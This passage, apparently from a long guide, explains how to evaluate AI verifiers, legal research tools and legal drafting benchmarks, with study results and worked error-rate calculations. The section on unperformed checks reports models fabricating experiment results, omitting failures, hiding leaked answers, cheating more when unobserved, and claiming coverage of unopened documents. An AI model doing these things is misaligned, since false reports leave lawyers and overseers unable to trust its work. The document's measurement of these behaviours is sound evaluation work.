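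These results come from software tasks, and the rates for legal memos could be quite different. They are still a good reason to distrust any vendor that reports how many errors its checker catches but not how often it flags sound work.

### Blind spots that models share

Two copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This was much more common if the models came from the same developer or shared a base architecture, and also more common among accurate models. A firm that upgrades both the model that writes and the model that checks may therefore get fewer errors overall, but the checker may miss a larger share of them.

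Using a checker from another developer helps only partly. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models on questions about images. The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, and all 17 together were statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* likewise found that mixing families lowered the correlation between errors but did not remove the blind spot.

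A stronger checker doesn't necessarily remove the problem either. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra was better at finding evidence and applying it correctly, but both models approved the faulty database recovery and rejected the sound video program. Since both come from OpenAI, the test doesn't show whether another developer's model would have done better.

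Self-preference, which Google also found among the judges in FACTS Grounding, is a separate problem. Anthropic had Claude models grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, and told them that either Claude or another company's model had produced each one. Mythos 5.1 gave scores about 0.1 points higher on a ten-point scale when told that the author was Claude. This effect is small, and a system can avoid it by not naming the author. Hiding the name doesn't prevent shared errors, however, because a checker that has learned the same false rule on extensions will approve an answer that applies the rule, whoever wrote it.

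### The forty-citation example

Suppose a memo has 40 citations and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

If a verifier catches 90% of the errors and the author corrects them, 0.2% of citations are still wrong. The chance of at least one bad citation falls to about 8%. This assumes that the verifier is equally likely to catch any error.

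If half of the errors are invisible to the verifier, it catches 90% of the other half, or 45% of the total. That leaves 1.1% of citations wrong and a 36% chance of at least one bad citation. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* expresses the same idea as a formula:

effective catch rate = q × (1 − ρ)

Here q is the verifier's nominal catch rate and ρ is the extent to which its failures overlap with the author's. If q is 0.9 and ρ is 0.5, the effective catch rate is 0.45.

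| Checking | Citations still wrong | Chance of at least one in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 55% |
| Verifier catches 90% of all errors | 0.2% | 8% |
| Verifier catches 90% of half the errors and none of the rest | 1.1% | 36% |
| The same limited verifier, run twice | 1.01% | 33% |
| The limited verifier, then an unrelated check that catches half of what remains | 0.55% | 20% |

The last two rows show that adding a second kind of check is more useful than running the same one twice. Repeating the verifier hardly lowers the risk, even though the table assumes that the two runs miss different visible errors, while adding a much weaker check with different blind spots lowers it by almost half.

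An error that is found but not fixed does as much harm as one that is missed. If a verifier caught 90% of all errors but the author fixed only half of those, as the command-line agents did, the chance of a bad citation would again be 36%. Lawyers should be able to fix a larger share, because deleting an invented case is easier than repairing software.

False alarms also make the verifier less useful. The memo contains an average of 0.8 bad citations, and the limited verifier catches an average of 0.36. If it also flags 5% of sound citations, it raises about two false alarms per memo, or more than five for every real error it finds. A lawyer who gets used to dismissing flags may also dismiss a correct one.

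### Reports of checks that never happened

An agent may claim to have run a check that it skipped. Anthropic gives an example from an early version of Mythos 5.1, which rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and proposed two strategies. The model reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it could not run code. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into text described the passage as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". In legal work, the equivalent would be an agent that reports checking all forty citations without opening the database.

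Developers now measure this behaviour, but in very different situations. Anthropic used a classifier to search its training records for final reports that clearly contradicted what the model had done. On comparable tasks, it found them in 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are probably too low, because Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases.

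Anthropic used a harder test for the earlier Mythos 5. It asked models to summarize records of coding work that contained obvious failures, such as tests that did not pass. It chose records in which the original model had misled the user, and sometimes added praise such as "Looks like you did a great job!" Most earlier Claude models left out the failures more than half the time. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's review of the system card, gives omission rates of 4.6% for Mythos 5 and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In another test, Mythos 5 came across leaked answers and failed to report them in about 25% of episodes, even when explicitly told to report them.

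OpenAI gave models coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty and checked for false claims about completed actions, tool access and verification. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. These ratios are good evidence of improvement, but a lawyer can't use them to calculate the chance that a particular report is false.

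Models may also behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Anthropic scored test transcripts for whether a model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 met that standard, but that Anthropic gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the effect can be large. On one task with a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. It also described some of its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code. peralice calls these findings very tentative.

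The best protection is to check the record of the agent's actions instead of relying on its report. *Veritas* describes a customer-service test in which one checker accepted an agent's work because the conversation included a date of birth, but a stricter one rejected it because the database had no record of an identity check. For citations, the software should log every database query and the document it returned, and mark a citation as checked only if the log contains both.

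### Testing a verifier with planted errors

A firm can measure a verifier by giving it drafts with known errors:

1. Collect memos that lawyers have fully checked and corrected.
2. Make a copy of each and plant one error in it. Across the set, include invented cases, misgrounded citations, wrong dates and missing authorities.
3. Run the verifier on both versions, with the documents and instructions it would normally have.
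4. Count an error as caught only if the verifier identifies that error. Count every flag on a clean memo as a false alarm.
5. Report the results separately for each kind of error, along with the cost and the time that lawyers spend reviewing flags.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) applies this design to records of agents' work. In one type of test, the researchers add a claim about an action that the agent never took. The matching control contains a claim that the record supports, so a verifier can't pass both versions by approving everything or rejecting everything. Giving no verdict counts as an error on either version, so a verifier can't improve its score by declining difficult cases.

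The verifier's report also has to make clear that the planted error is a mistake. In one of Anthropic's tests, a program treated missing ages as zero when calculating an average. Mythos 5 noticed every such flaw, but was more likely than Claude Opus 4.8 to describe these flaws as deliberate choices. In one case it called the zeros a "convention", though it did warn that they lowered the average. A busy reader could easily miss that this was a mistake.

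Small tests can make a verifier look more reliable than it is. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Legora, a legal software company, planted four errors in draft accounts. Its agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, compared 41 documents and found all four, including a £500,000 gap in the revenue note. With only four errors, the true catch rate could still be as low as 47%, and the article gives no count of false alarms. A larger test would give a more precise estimate. If a verifier caught 54 of 60 planted errors, for example, its true catch rate would probably be between 80% and 96%.

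Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Someone who changes a single date usually leaves the rest of the memo inconsistent with it. The misread date in the bankruptcy paragraph is harder to notice because the rest of the calculation follows from it, so a checker that reads only that paragraph would find no contradiction. Natural errors are also more likely to come from false beliefs that the author and checker share, whereas people who plant errors tend to choose plainly wrong ones.

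A firm should therefore add real mistakes to its test set, especially those that lawyers found after the verifier had approved a draft. Such mistakes are rare and take time to collect, but they are the best evidence of which errors the verifier misses. If it catches 90% of planted errors but only half of the real ones, the firm should use the lower figure in the forty-citation calculation.

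## Testing answers to legal research questions

When vendors first sold AI tools for legal research, they said that retrieving real documents would largely prevent hallucination. Magesh and colleagues tested that claim in spring 2024 on Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and on two Thomson Reuters products, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. They also ran GPT-4 without search for comparison. They preregistered the study, filing their 202 questions with an outside registry before running the tests, so they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong.

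The questions were of four types:

- 80 general research questions, such as bar exam problems and questions about what a case held
- 70 questions that depend on place or time, such as points on which appeals courts disagree
- 22 questions with a false premise, including a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels
- 30 questions of plain fact, such as who wrote an opinion

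The researchers graded every response by hand, using the separate labels for correctness and grounding described in the first section. Another grader, who had only the written instructions, relabelled 48 responses and agreed with the original outcome on 85% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
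| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

An incomplete response is either a refusal or a correct answer with no citations for its main points. The last column, calculated from the others, shows that the usual summary of "17% to 33%" makes Ask Practical Law AI look more reliable than it was. That tool searched only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, so it often had nothing to answer from, and its complete answers were about as unreliable as Westlaw's. Westlaw's high hallucination rate is probably due in part to the length of its responses, which averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI.

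Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, so their results do not show error rates for everyday use. The results are also old, because the team ran the tests between March and May 2024, when Westlaw's tool appeared to rely on GPT-4. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterwards and wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the team published its first results. The study is still useful because it examines closely how the tools failed.

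### Real cases cited for the wrong thing

Misgrounding can be hard to notice even for a reader who looks up the source. One answer from Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* as establishing that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money. *Robers* is a real case on that question, but the Supreme Court held the opposite. A lawyer who looked it up would see that it concerned collateral for fraudulent loans and might well stop there. Magesh and colleagues coded the response as incorrect rather than misgrounded because the statement itself is false, but, as in a misgrounded response, the cited case does not support the claim.

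Lexis+ AI made a stranger mistake when the team asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. It cited a real decision, *Luther v. Locke*, which another judge had written. The search had probably matched the fictional judge's first name to the plaintiff's surname. Because the link worked, the citation would still meet LexisNexis's promise.

One of Westlaw's errors resembles the *Kontrick* mistake in the bankruptcy paragraph from the first section. According to the tool's answer, a paragraph in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure makes a similar deadline jurisdictional, but no such paragraph exists. The claim seems to come from a 1996 court opinion that the tool had retrieved. The opinion was real and on the right subject, but *Kontrick* probably made it obsolete in 2004.

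### The 2025 comparison with lawyers

These results don't show whether a lawyer would have done better. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a report by a company that tests AI models, compared four products with practising lawyers on 200 questions about US law. Law firms supplied the questions and the reference answers. Three of the products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, were built for lawyers, and the fourth was ChatGPT. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each response without knowing its source.

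Accuracy made up 50% of the score, authoritativeness (whether the response cited relevant and valid law) 40%, and appropriateness (whether a colleague or client could use it without changes) 10%. The four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for the lawyers, and each product beat the lawyers on all three criteria. ChatGPT matched the legal products' average accuracy of 80% but scored six points lower than they did for authoritativeness.

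The lawyers came from a US firm and had experience doing research for clients. They had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI, but they could not ask follow-up questions. The result therefore compares AI products with lawyers working without AI, and it doesn't show how well a lawyer using one of the products would do.

The scoring may also have favoured long answers. Vals AI notes that the lawyers wrote shorter responses, which sometimes omitted elements of the reference answers, but received fewer scores of zero. The lawyers still did better on four of the ten question types, especially on questions that needed context or judgement. Because the score is a weighted average, even a response with the wrong legal conclusion could score 50% if its sources were excellent and its presentation perfect.

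The winning margins in the Vals AI report are hard to reconcile with its overall scores. The products' average score was higher than the lawyers' on 75% of questions, reportedly by an average of 31 points, while the lawyers led by 9 points on the rest. Those margins would give the products an overall lead of about 21 points, but the lead in the published scores is between 5 and 9 points. Vals AI must have calculated the margins in some other way, so the overall scores are safer to quote.

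Vals AI's legal research report left out the companies that dominate the market, so it provides no evidence about the research tools that most US lawyers already pay for. *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, a trade news article, notes their absence in its headline. LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters, Harvey and vLex did not take part, although Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025) lists the last three among the vendors in an earlier Vals study of other legal tasks. Some vendors had signed up for research in that earlier study but chose to stay out once research became a separate report. Vals AI also lets vendors withdraw before publication, so the products in the final report may be better than average.

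### Legal Research Bench

Vals AI's newer test has a much stricter pass mark. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 413 questions by practising attorneys, who spent about four hours on each. Each question has a list of criteria, nine on average, that a correct answer must meet. The main measure is the all-pass rate, the share of questions on which a response meets every criterion and its cited links pass a check. The models work as agents that can search the web and CourtListener, a free case-law database, for up to three hours per question.

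The current scores come from the leaderboard, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which uses 208 questions that the company keeps private. These are some of the results as of November 5:

| Model | All-pass rate | Questions passed | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.8% | 116 | $8.74 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 55.3% | 115 | $0.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 115 | $6.76 |
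| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.3% | 115 | $23.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.1% | 100 | $21.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.8% | 91 | $2.82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4% | 82 | $10.58 |

A single question separates the first four models, and because the test has 208 questions, the leader's true rate could be from about 49% to 62%. Scores on the leaderboard have clearly improved since the first half of 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 led, but the best models still miss something essential on more than four questions in ten.

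Surprisingly, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 18 more questions here than GPT-6 Astra, even though OpenAI found that Astra made far fewer factual errors in conversations that users had flagged. Some of the gap in passes may be chance, and Sol used five times as many tokens per question. Still, a model can make fewer false statements than its predecessor without giving more complete answers. The all-pass rate also gives no credit for abstaining, so an agent that reports that it could not find the controlling case scores the same as one that invents a case.

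With partial credit, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85% of the available points in the paper, but it passed only 43% of the 413 questions. If a model had an independent 85% chance of meeting each of nine criteria, it would meet all nine only 23% of the time. The actual pass rate is higher because missed criteria tend to cluster in the same questions.

The missing pieces were often important. Drozdov and colleagues gave the central legal conclusion of each question the highest weight. Across the 13 models in the paper, 29.5% of responses missed at least one criterion of that weight (about 41% of all failures). Another 4.3% met every criterion but failed the link check (about 6% of failures). The other failed responses missed only lower-weighted criteria, which could still include a required statute or a controlling case.

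A response can therefore fail without containing a hallucination. It might also pass with one, because the criteria list what a correct answer must contain, and an extra false sentence might not violate any of them. So the leader's failure rate of 44% isn't comparable with the hallucination rates of 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues measured.

The grades come from a judge model, GPT-5.4. Drozdov and colleagues found that it agreed with the majority vote of three attorneys on 87.4% of 341 criteria, while the average attorney agreed with the majority on 83.4%. However, the published error figures imply that the judge passed about one in six of the criteria that the attorneys had failed. It also failed about one in ten that they had passed, so the errors partly cancel out. It agreed with the attorneys on 39 of 45 whole responses. This is good enough for ranking models whose scores are far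 apart, but a pass on any one answer does not prove to a lawyer that the answer is complete.

### What better retrieval fixes

Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8's all-pass rate fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. The 13 models' rates fell by an average of 22.5 percentage points, and the weakest model with tools beat the strongest without them. Current models evidently can't answer legal research questions from memory and need to find and read the law.

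Finding the right law takes more than access to a database. OpenAI released Astra for Law in September 2026, and *Introducing Astra for Law* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as GPT-6 Astra with settings, tools and context for legal work. *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) reports that it combines instructions for legal analysis with an index of cases, statutes, regulations, court rules and administrative decisions at more than 230 million web addresses. OpenAI tested it on 200 questions from Legal Research Bench. Astra for Law answered 54.0% correctly, compared with 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search. On case-law questions, it found 24% more of the cases in the reference answers. In a separate test, it retrieved up to 54% more of the passages that the testers were looking for, a figure unrelated to the 54.0% score.

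A gain of 15 points on 200 questions is too large to be chance, but its cause is less certain because OpenAI changed both the search index and the instructions. Access to case law alone probably does not explain the gain. The index takes its cases from CourtListener, which every model on Vals AI's leaderboard can also search, and GPT-6 Astra scored only 39.4% on that leaderboard. The gain may have come from the index's other sources, how well it retrieves the right passage, or the added instructions.

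The 54.0% also isn't directly comparable with the scores on the November leaderboard, because OpenAI used the 200 validation questions, which Vals AI licenses to outside companies, rather than the 208 private ones. A developer with access to the validation questions could tune a product to them, though there is no sign that OpenAI did. If Astra for Law scored the same on the private questions, it would be roughly level with the leading general models, which reached 55% without a special index.

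Better retrieval mainly helps a model avoid missing a controlling case or inventing one. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases.

### What it leaves

A model can find the right case and still misread it. Magesh and colleagues compared the documents that each tool had retrieved with what it wrote. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but to only 20% of Westlaw's. Errors of reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. If perfect retrieval had prevented every hallucination in which poor retrieval played a part, Westlaw's rate would have fallen only from 33% to about 26%, and Lexis+ AI's from 17% to about 9%. These estimates are rough because the researchers could not see which passages reached the model, and today's models reason much better. But the kinds of error that remain are easy to recognise:

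- **Wrong holding.** The tools confused what a court decided with what somebody argued. Westlaw's tool stated that an appeals court had found a federal statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument to that effect.
- **Wrong jurisdiction or court.** The same tool claimed that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which is impossible.
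- **Overruled law.** Lexis+ AI presented the rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as valid and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is the decision that overturned it.
- **Incomplete answer.** A response can describe one line of cases accurately and omit another that points the other way.

Newer results suggest that models still have more trouble reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of different states, than determining whether a rule remains good law. In the paper on Legal Research Bench, models passed 20.4% of questions that required reconciling authorities and 28.7% of those about whether a rule is still good law, compared with 27.2% overall. Every model did worse on the reconciliation questions than on the rest, and the gap remained after Drozdov and colleagues allowed for the number of criteria and sources. The 2025 comparison had found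 a similar pattern, with scores 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although it included only 14 such questions.

More searching doesn't seem to solve this. Kimi K2.6 made 112 tool calls per question and passed 15.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 29 and passed 42.9%. The stronger agents spent more of their effort reading and checking what they found.

### Three checks on a citation

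A lawyer who receives an AI-written answer has to check three separate things.

| Check | What it takes | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | A search of a case-law database, which a program can do | *Ostrander-Pell*, the invented bankruptcy case |
| The source supports the sentence | Opening the source and reading the relevant passage | *Robers*, cited for the opposite of its holding |
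| The legal conclusion is correct | Looking for later decisions, contrary authority and facts that change the result | A decision that a higher or fuller court has since overruled |

A cited case can exist and support an answer's claim but no longer be good law. Westlaw's tool reported that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had held that a state takes clients' property when it uses the interest on pooled trust accounts for charity. A panel of the court's judges did hold this, but a larger group of its judges later overruled the panel. A lawyer would learn this only by checking what happened to the case afterwards.

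An answer can also reach the right conclusion without adequate citations. One public question in Legal Research Bench concerns a Virginia haulage company that leased two refrigerated trailers from a finance company. The trailers broke down and their manufacturer went bankrupt, so the company wants to stop paying. Kimi K2.6 met every criterion on this question but cited no authority, so it failed. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities, all of which passed the link check, but missed one criterion. Grok 4.3 earned 76% of the points without searching the case-law database. Looking up the citations alone would not have shown that Claude's answer was incomplete or that Kimi's met every criterion.

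Legal Research Bench confirms that each link works and leads to the named authority, and its criteria test the conclusion, but it has no general check that each cited source supports the sentence it follows. Magesh and colleagues checked this by hand, which is one reason their test had only 202 questions. Because a benchmark score may not include this check, a firm that relies on one should still read the cited passages in a sample of answers.

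Checking citations also misses false statements that have no citation. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly saw Westlaw's tool state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software wrote the sentence first and then withheld the citation because Westlaw's database had flagged the case as bad law. If so, the software removed the reader's easiest way to discover the error when it should have removed the sentence.

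## Testing complete legal drafts

Much of a junior lawyer's work involves writing documents, such as a memo on the risks of an acquisition. Overlooking one contract can make such a memo inadequate even if every sentence in it is true. The best-known test of such documents is the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released in May 2026.

### The acquisition memo

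*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) illustrates LAB with the fictional purchase of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. The agent gets a short instruction, written the way a partner would write to an associate, and a data room, the collection of company documents that a buyer inspects before a deal. The data room contains eight material contracts, mixed with papers that may be irrelevant, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. The agent has to find the change-of-control provisions, which are clauses that take effect when a company gets a new owner. It then has to assess the risk to the deal, recommend next steps and draft a memo for the deal team and the board.

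The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the documents. Each issue has four to nine criteria, on the facts, severity, money at stake and recommended action. A simple criterion is whether the memo mentions that an exclusive licence from a company called Pinnacle stops being exclusive after the sale. Harder ones require the memo to total the financial exposure or reconcile contracts that define a change of control differently.

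The memo earns credit only if it passes all 57. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks is "materially incomplete" rather than 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the terms of the deal or surface after it closes.

The benchmark's first release had about 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas. According to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, it now has 1,749 tasks with more than 100,000 criteria, and practising lawyers created the tasks by breaking real client matters into work a partner would delegate. The original grading had no separate check for fabrication.

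### A zero for fabrication

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of Harvey's benchmark on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private, five from each practice area. The agents work offline from the supplied documents. According to its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the current version adds a check of every draft against those documents, and any draft with a material hallucination scores zero.

To check a draft, one judge model lists possible false statements and quotes the evidence. A second, sceptical judge re-examines each item and upholds it, dismisses it or merges it with another. The judges look for contradictions of the documents, content attributed to documents that don't contain it, and specific claims about the matter with no basis in the record. They label each upheld error material or minor, and minor errors don't affect the score.

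GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade every criterion separately. A draft's score is the share of these three judges that pass it on every criterion, so a draft that fails a single criterion with one judge and none with the other two scores two-thirds.

Artificial Analysis added the hallucination rule after Harvey's studies of lawyers' preferences. Experts in those studies named hallucinations as a primary factor in choosing between two otherwise comprehensive responses. This is a good reason to penalise fabrication, but it doesn't show that lawyers would prefer an incomplete draft without hallucinations to a complete one with a few, since the drafts they compared were otherwise comprehensive.

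These are some current results, with each model at its maximum effort setting. The hallucination rule counts toward the all-pass rate but not the criterion pass rate.

| Model | All-pass rate | Criterion pass rate | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
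| GPT-6 Astra | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Each model attempted each task once. With 120 tasks, the true rate for Astra for Law could range from about 15% to 29%, and its lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is seven tasks. Astra for Law also has a built-in legal search index, so the comparison tests the index as well as the models.

When the first version of Harvey LAB-AA launched in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2%, about twice its successor's current score (Artificial Analysis, *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA*, 2026). That version had a single judge, an earlier set of tasks and no hallucination rule, so the newer model's lower score is not evidence that it writes worse drafts.

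### What ending fabrication would gain

The judges confirm 0.03 material hallucinations per task for Astra for Law, or about three per hundred drafts. Even if each is in a different draft, at most about three drafts in a hundred fail under the rule solely because of a hallucination. Eliminating these hallucinations would therefore raise the all-pass rate from 20.8% to about 24% at most.

The gain would almost certainly be smaller than three points, because it would reach three only if all three drafts were otherwise perfect. If drafts with a hallucination meet all their criteria about as often as the rest, the gain is roughly 0.6 points. Either way, about three-quarters of the drafts would still fail because they miss something the rubric requires.

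GPT-6 Astra and Astra for Law 6.2 both have a hallucination rate of 0.03, but GPT-6 Astra's all-pass rate is less than half that of Astra for Law 6.2. Nearly all of that difference must come from how complete and correct the drafts are in other respects.

Muse Spark 1.3, by contrast, meets more criteria than any other model in the table but averages 1.68 material hallucinations per draft, so this method sets no useful upper limit on how much it could gain. If the hallucinations were spread randomly across drafts, about 19% of drafts (e^−1.68) would have none. About four drafts in five would then fail under the hallucination rule, however well they did on the rubric, and fabrication would be the main obstacle to a higher score.

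### Why 94% of criteria can mean few complete drafts

If a rubric has 60 criteria and a model independently has a 94.4% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting all of them is 0.944⁶⁰, or about 3%. The rubrics in Artificial Analysis' version have between 44 and 90 criteria, with a median of 55. The same calculation gives about 8% for the shortest and 0.6% for the longest.

Astra for Law meets every criterion on 20.8% of tasks, roughly seven times the 3% expected if misses were independent. Its misses must therefore be concentrated in some of the drafts. In a hundred tasks with 60 criteria each, a model that meets 94.4% of the criteria misses 336. If those misses were spread evenly, each draft would have three or four and none would pass. If 21 drafts had no misses, the other 79 would average just over four each.

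The Crestview rubric suggests one reason failures cluster. An agent that overlooks a contract will probably fail the criteria on its facts, its severity, the financial exposure and the recommended action together. Some tasks are also harder than others. Clustering mostly helps reviewers, because four faults with one cause are easier to find and repair than four unrelated ones. But a lawyer still has to review every draft, because clustering doesn't show which ones are free of faults.

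For the same reason, small gains matter a lot when a model already meets most criteria. With 60 independent criteria per task, a model would need to meet each one 98.9% of the time to pass half its tasks. Going from 94.4% to 97% would raise the predicted all-pass rate from 3% to 16%.

The average share of criteria met can also rise with almost no increase in the number of drafts that meet them all. In *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) added written procedures and automatic checks to several agents and ran them on LAB's 1,251 public tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from meeting 82.8% of criteria to 90.2%, but the share of its drafts that met every criterion rose only from 11.8% to 12.0%. Most of the newly met criteria must have been in drafts that still missed others. GPT-5.5 made a similar gain in criteria, from 79.8% to 89.9%, but its complete drafts rose from 47 to 137.

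### Vals AI's version

Vals AI also tests models on 120 private tasks from Harvey, but without a hallucination rule, and its ranking is very different. In *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated on November 19, Gemini 4 Argon leads with 27.1%, GPT-6.2 Astra is twelfth with 16.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 is 37th of 44 with 5.0%. Muse Ember, which costs 12 cents a task, scores 25.0%. As on the other leaderboard, the criterion pass rates are close together, with Gemini 4 Argon meeting 96.3% of the criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra 94.6%.

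The two versions differ in several other ways:

| | Artificial Analysis | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Material hallucination | Draft scores zero | No penalty |
| Judges | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| What the judges see of the task | Full instructions | Title only, under Harvey's protocol |
| Software around the model | Artificial Analysis' own, with general tools | Harvey's, with six tools and added skills for Word, PowerPoint and Excel files |
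| Wrong filename | Counts as a missing document | Harvey's looser matching |

Any of these could change a score. The software alone can make a large difference. In Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model* (2026), an automated process rewrote the code around an open model without changing the model itself. On tasks held out from that process, the model's all-pass rate rose from 0% to 5.0% and its criterion pass rate from 63.4% to 80.1%.

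We can estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the hallucination rule by multiplying Vals AI's score by the share of drafts with no material hallucinations. If hallucinations occur at random, that share is e^−h, where h is the average number of material hallucinations per task. The result is the model's predicted score if the rule were the only difference.

| Model | Vals AI | Hallucinations per task | Predicted with the rule | Artificial Analysis |
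|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 0.89 | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 0.62 | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Qwen4 Max | 21.3% | 0.36 | 14.8% | 9.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 0.74 | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 0.06 | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 0.03 | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 0.75 | 2.4% | 7.2% |

For five of the seven models, the prediction is within two points of the actual score. Some of this closeness is luck, given the small samples and the differences in judges, tools and perhaps effort settings. But the two OpenAI models score about the same on both boards, while the four from Meta, Alibaba and SpaceXAI score around half as much on the board that penalises hallucinations. The penalty probably explains most of the difference in ranking among these models.

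Claude Fable 5.2 is the exception because its main problem is incomplete drafts. It hallucinates about as often as Grok 4.7 but passes only 5% of tasks even without the rule. Muse Spark 1.3 is not on Vals AI's board, but the similarly named Muse Spark Open scores 25.0% there. If Muse Spark 1.3 would also pass a quarter of its tasks without the rule, then fabrication makes it fail nearly two-thirds of those tasks, and the other three-quarters of its drafts would be incomplete even with no hallucinations.

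### What the drafts leave out

Geng and Liu used the judge's written reasons to sort the failed criteria on the public tasks by cause. The table shows each cause as a share of all criteria for two agents without the added procedures.

| Cause of failure | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts or names | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| Numbers and dates | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Use of legal rules | 2.0% | 1.5% |
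| Form of the document | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Incomplete coverage | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Grounding in sources | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Other named causes | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Unclassified | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| **All failures** | **20.2%** | **17.2%** |

Missing facts, numbers and dates account for about 40% of the failures, and poor grounding in sources for only 3% or 4%. The grounding figure probably understates hallucination, since some of the wrong numbers and dates must be misreadings of a document. The script that sorted the failures left a quarter or more of them unclassified. Both models are several months old, and the leading models now miss far fewer criteria. Even so, the pattern fits the low hallucination rates of the Astra models, whose drafts mostly fail for other reasons.

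The material missing from the drafts was often in the data room. Geng and Liu found that agents opened many files and ran many commands, but kept no list of which documents, figures and sections the finished draft had to cover. Some claimed to have covered documents they never opened. The mix of causes of failure was similar in all 24 practice areas, so the same checks could help with both tax and litigation.

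Geng and Liu's own checks cut GPT-5.5's failures from 20.2% to 10.1% of criteria. Failures of form and grounding fell fastest, and missing facts remained the largest named cause. The result may overstate how well the method works, because the system contains 1,251 written procedures for a benchmark with 1,251 tasks. Geng and Liu removed facts about individual tasks from the procedures, but the procedures might still fit a firm's own matters less well.

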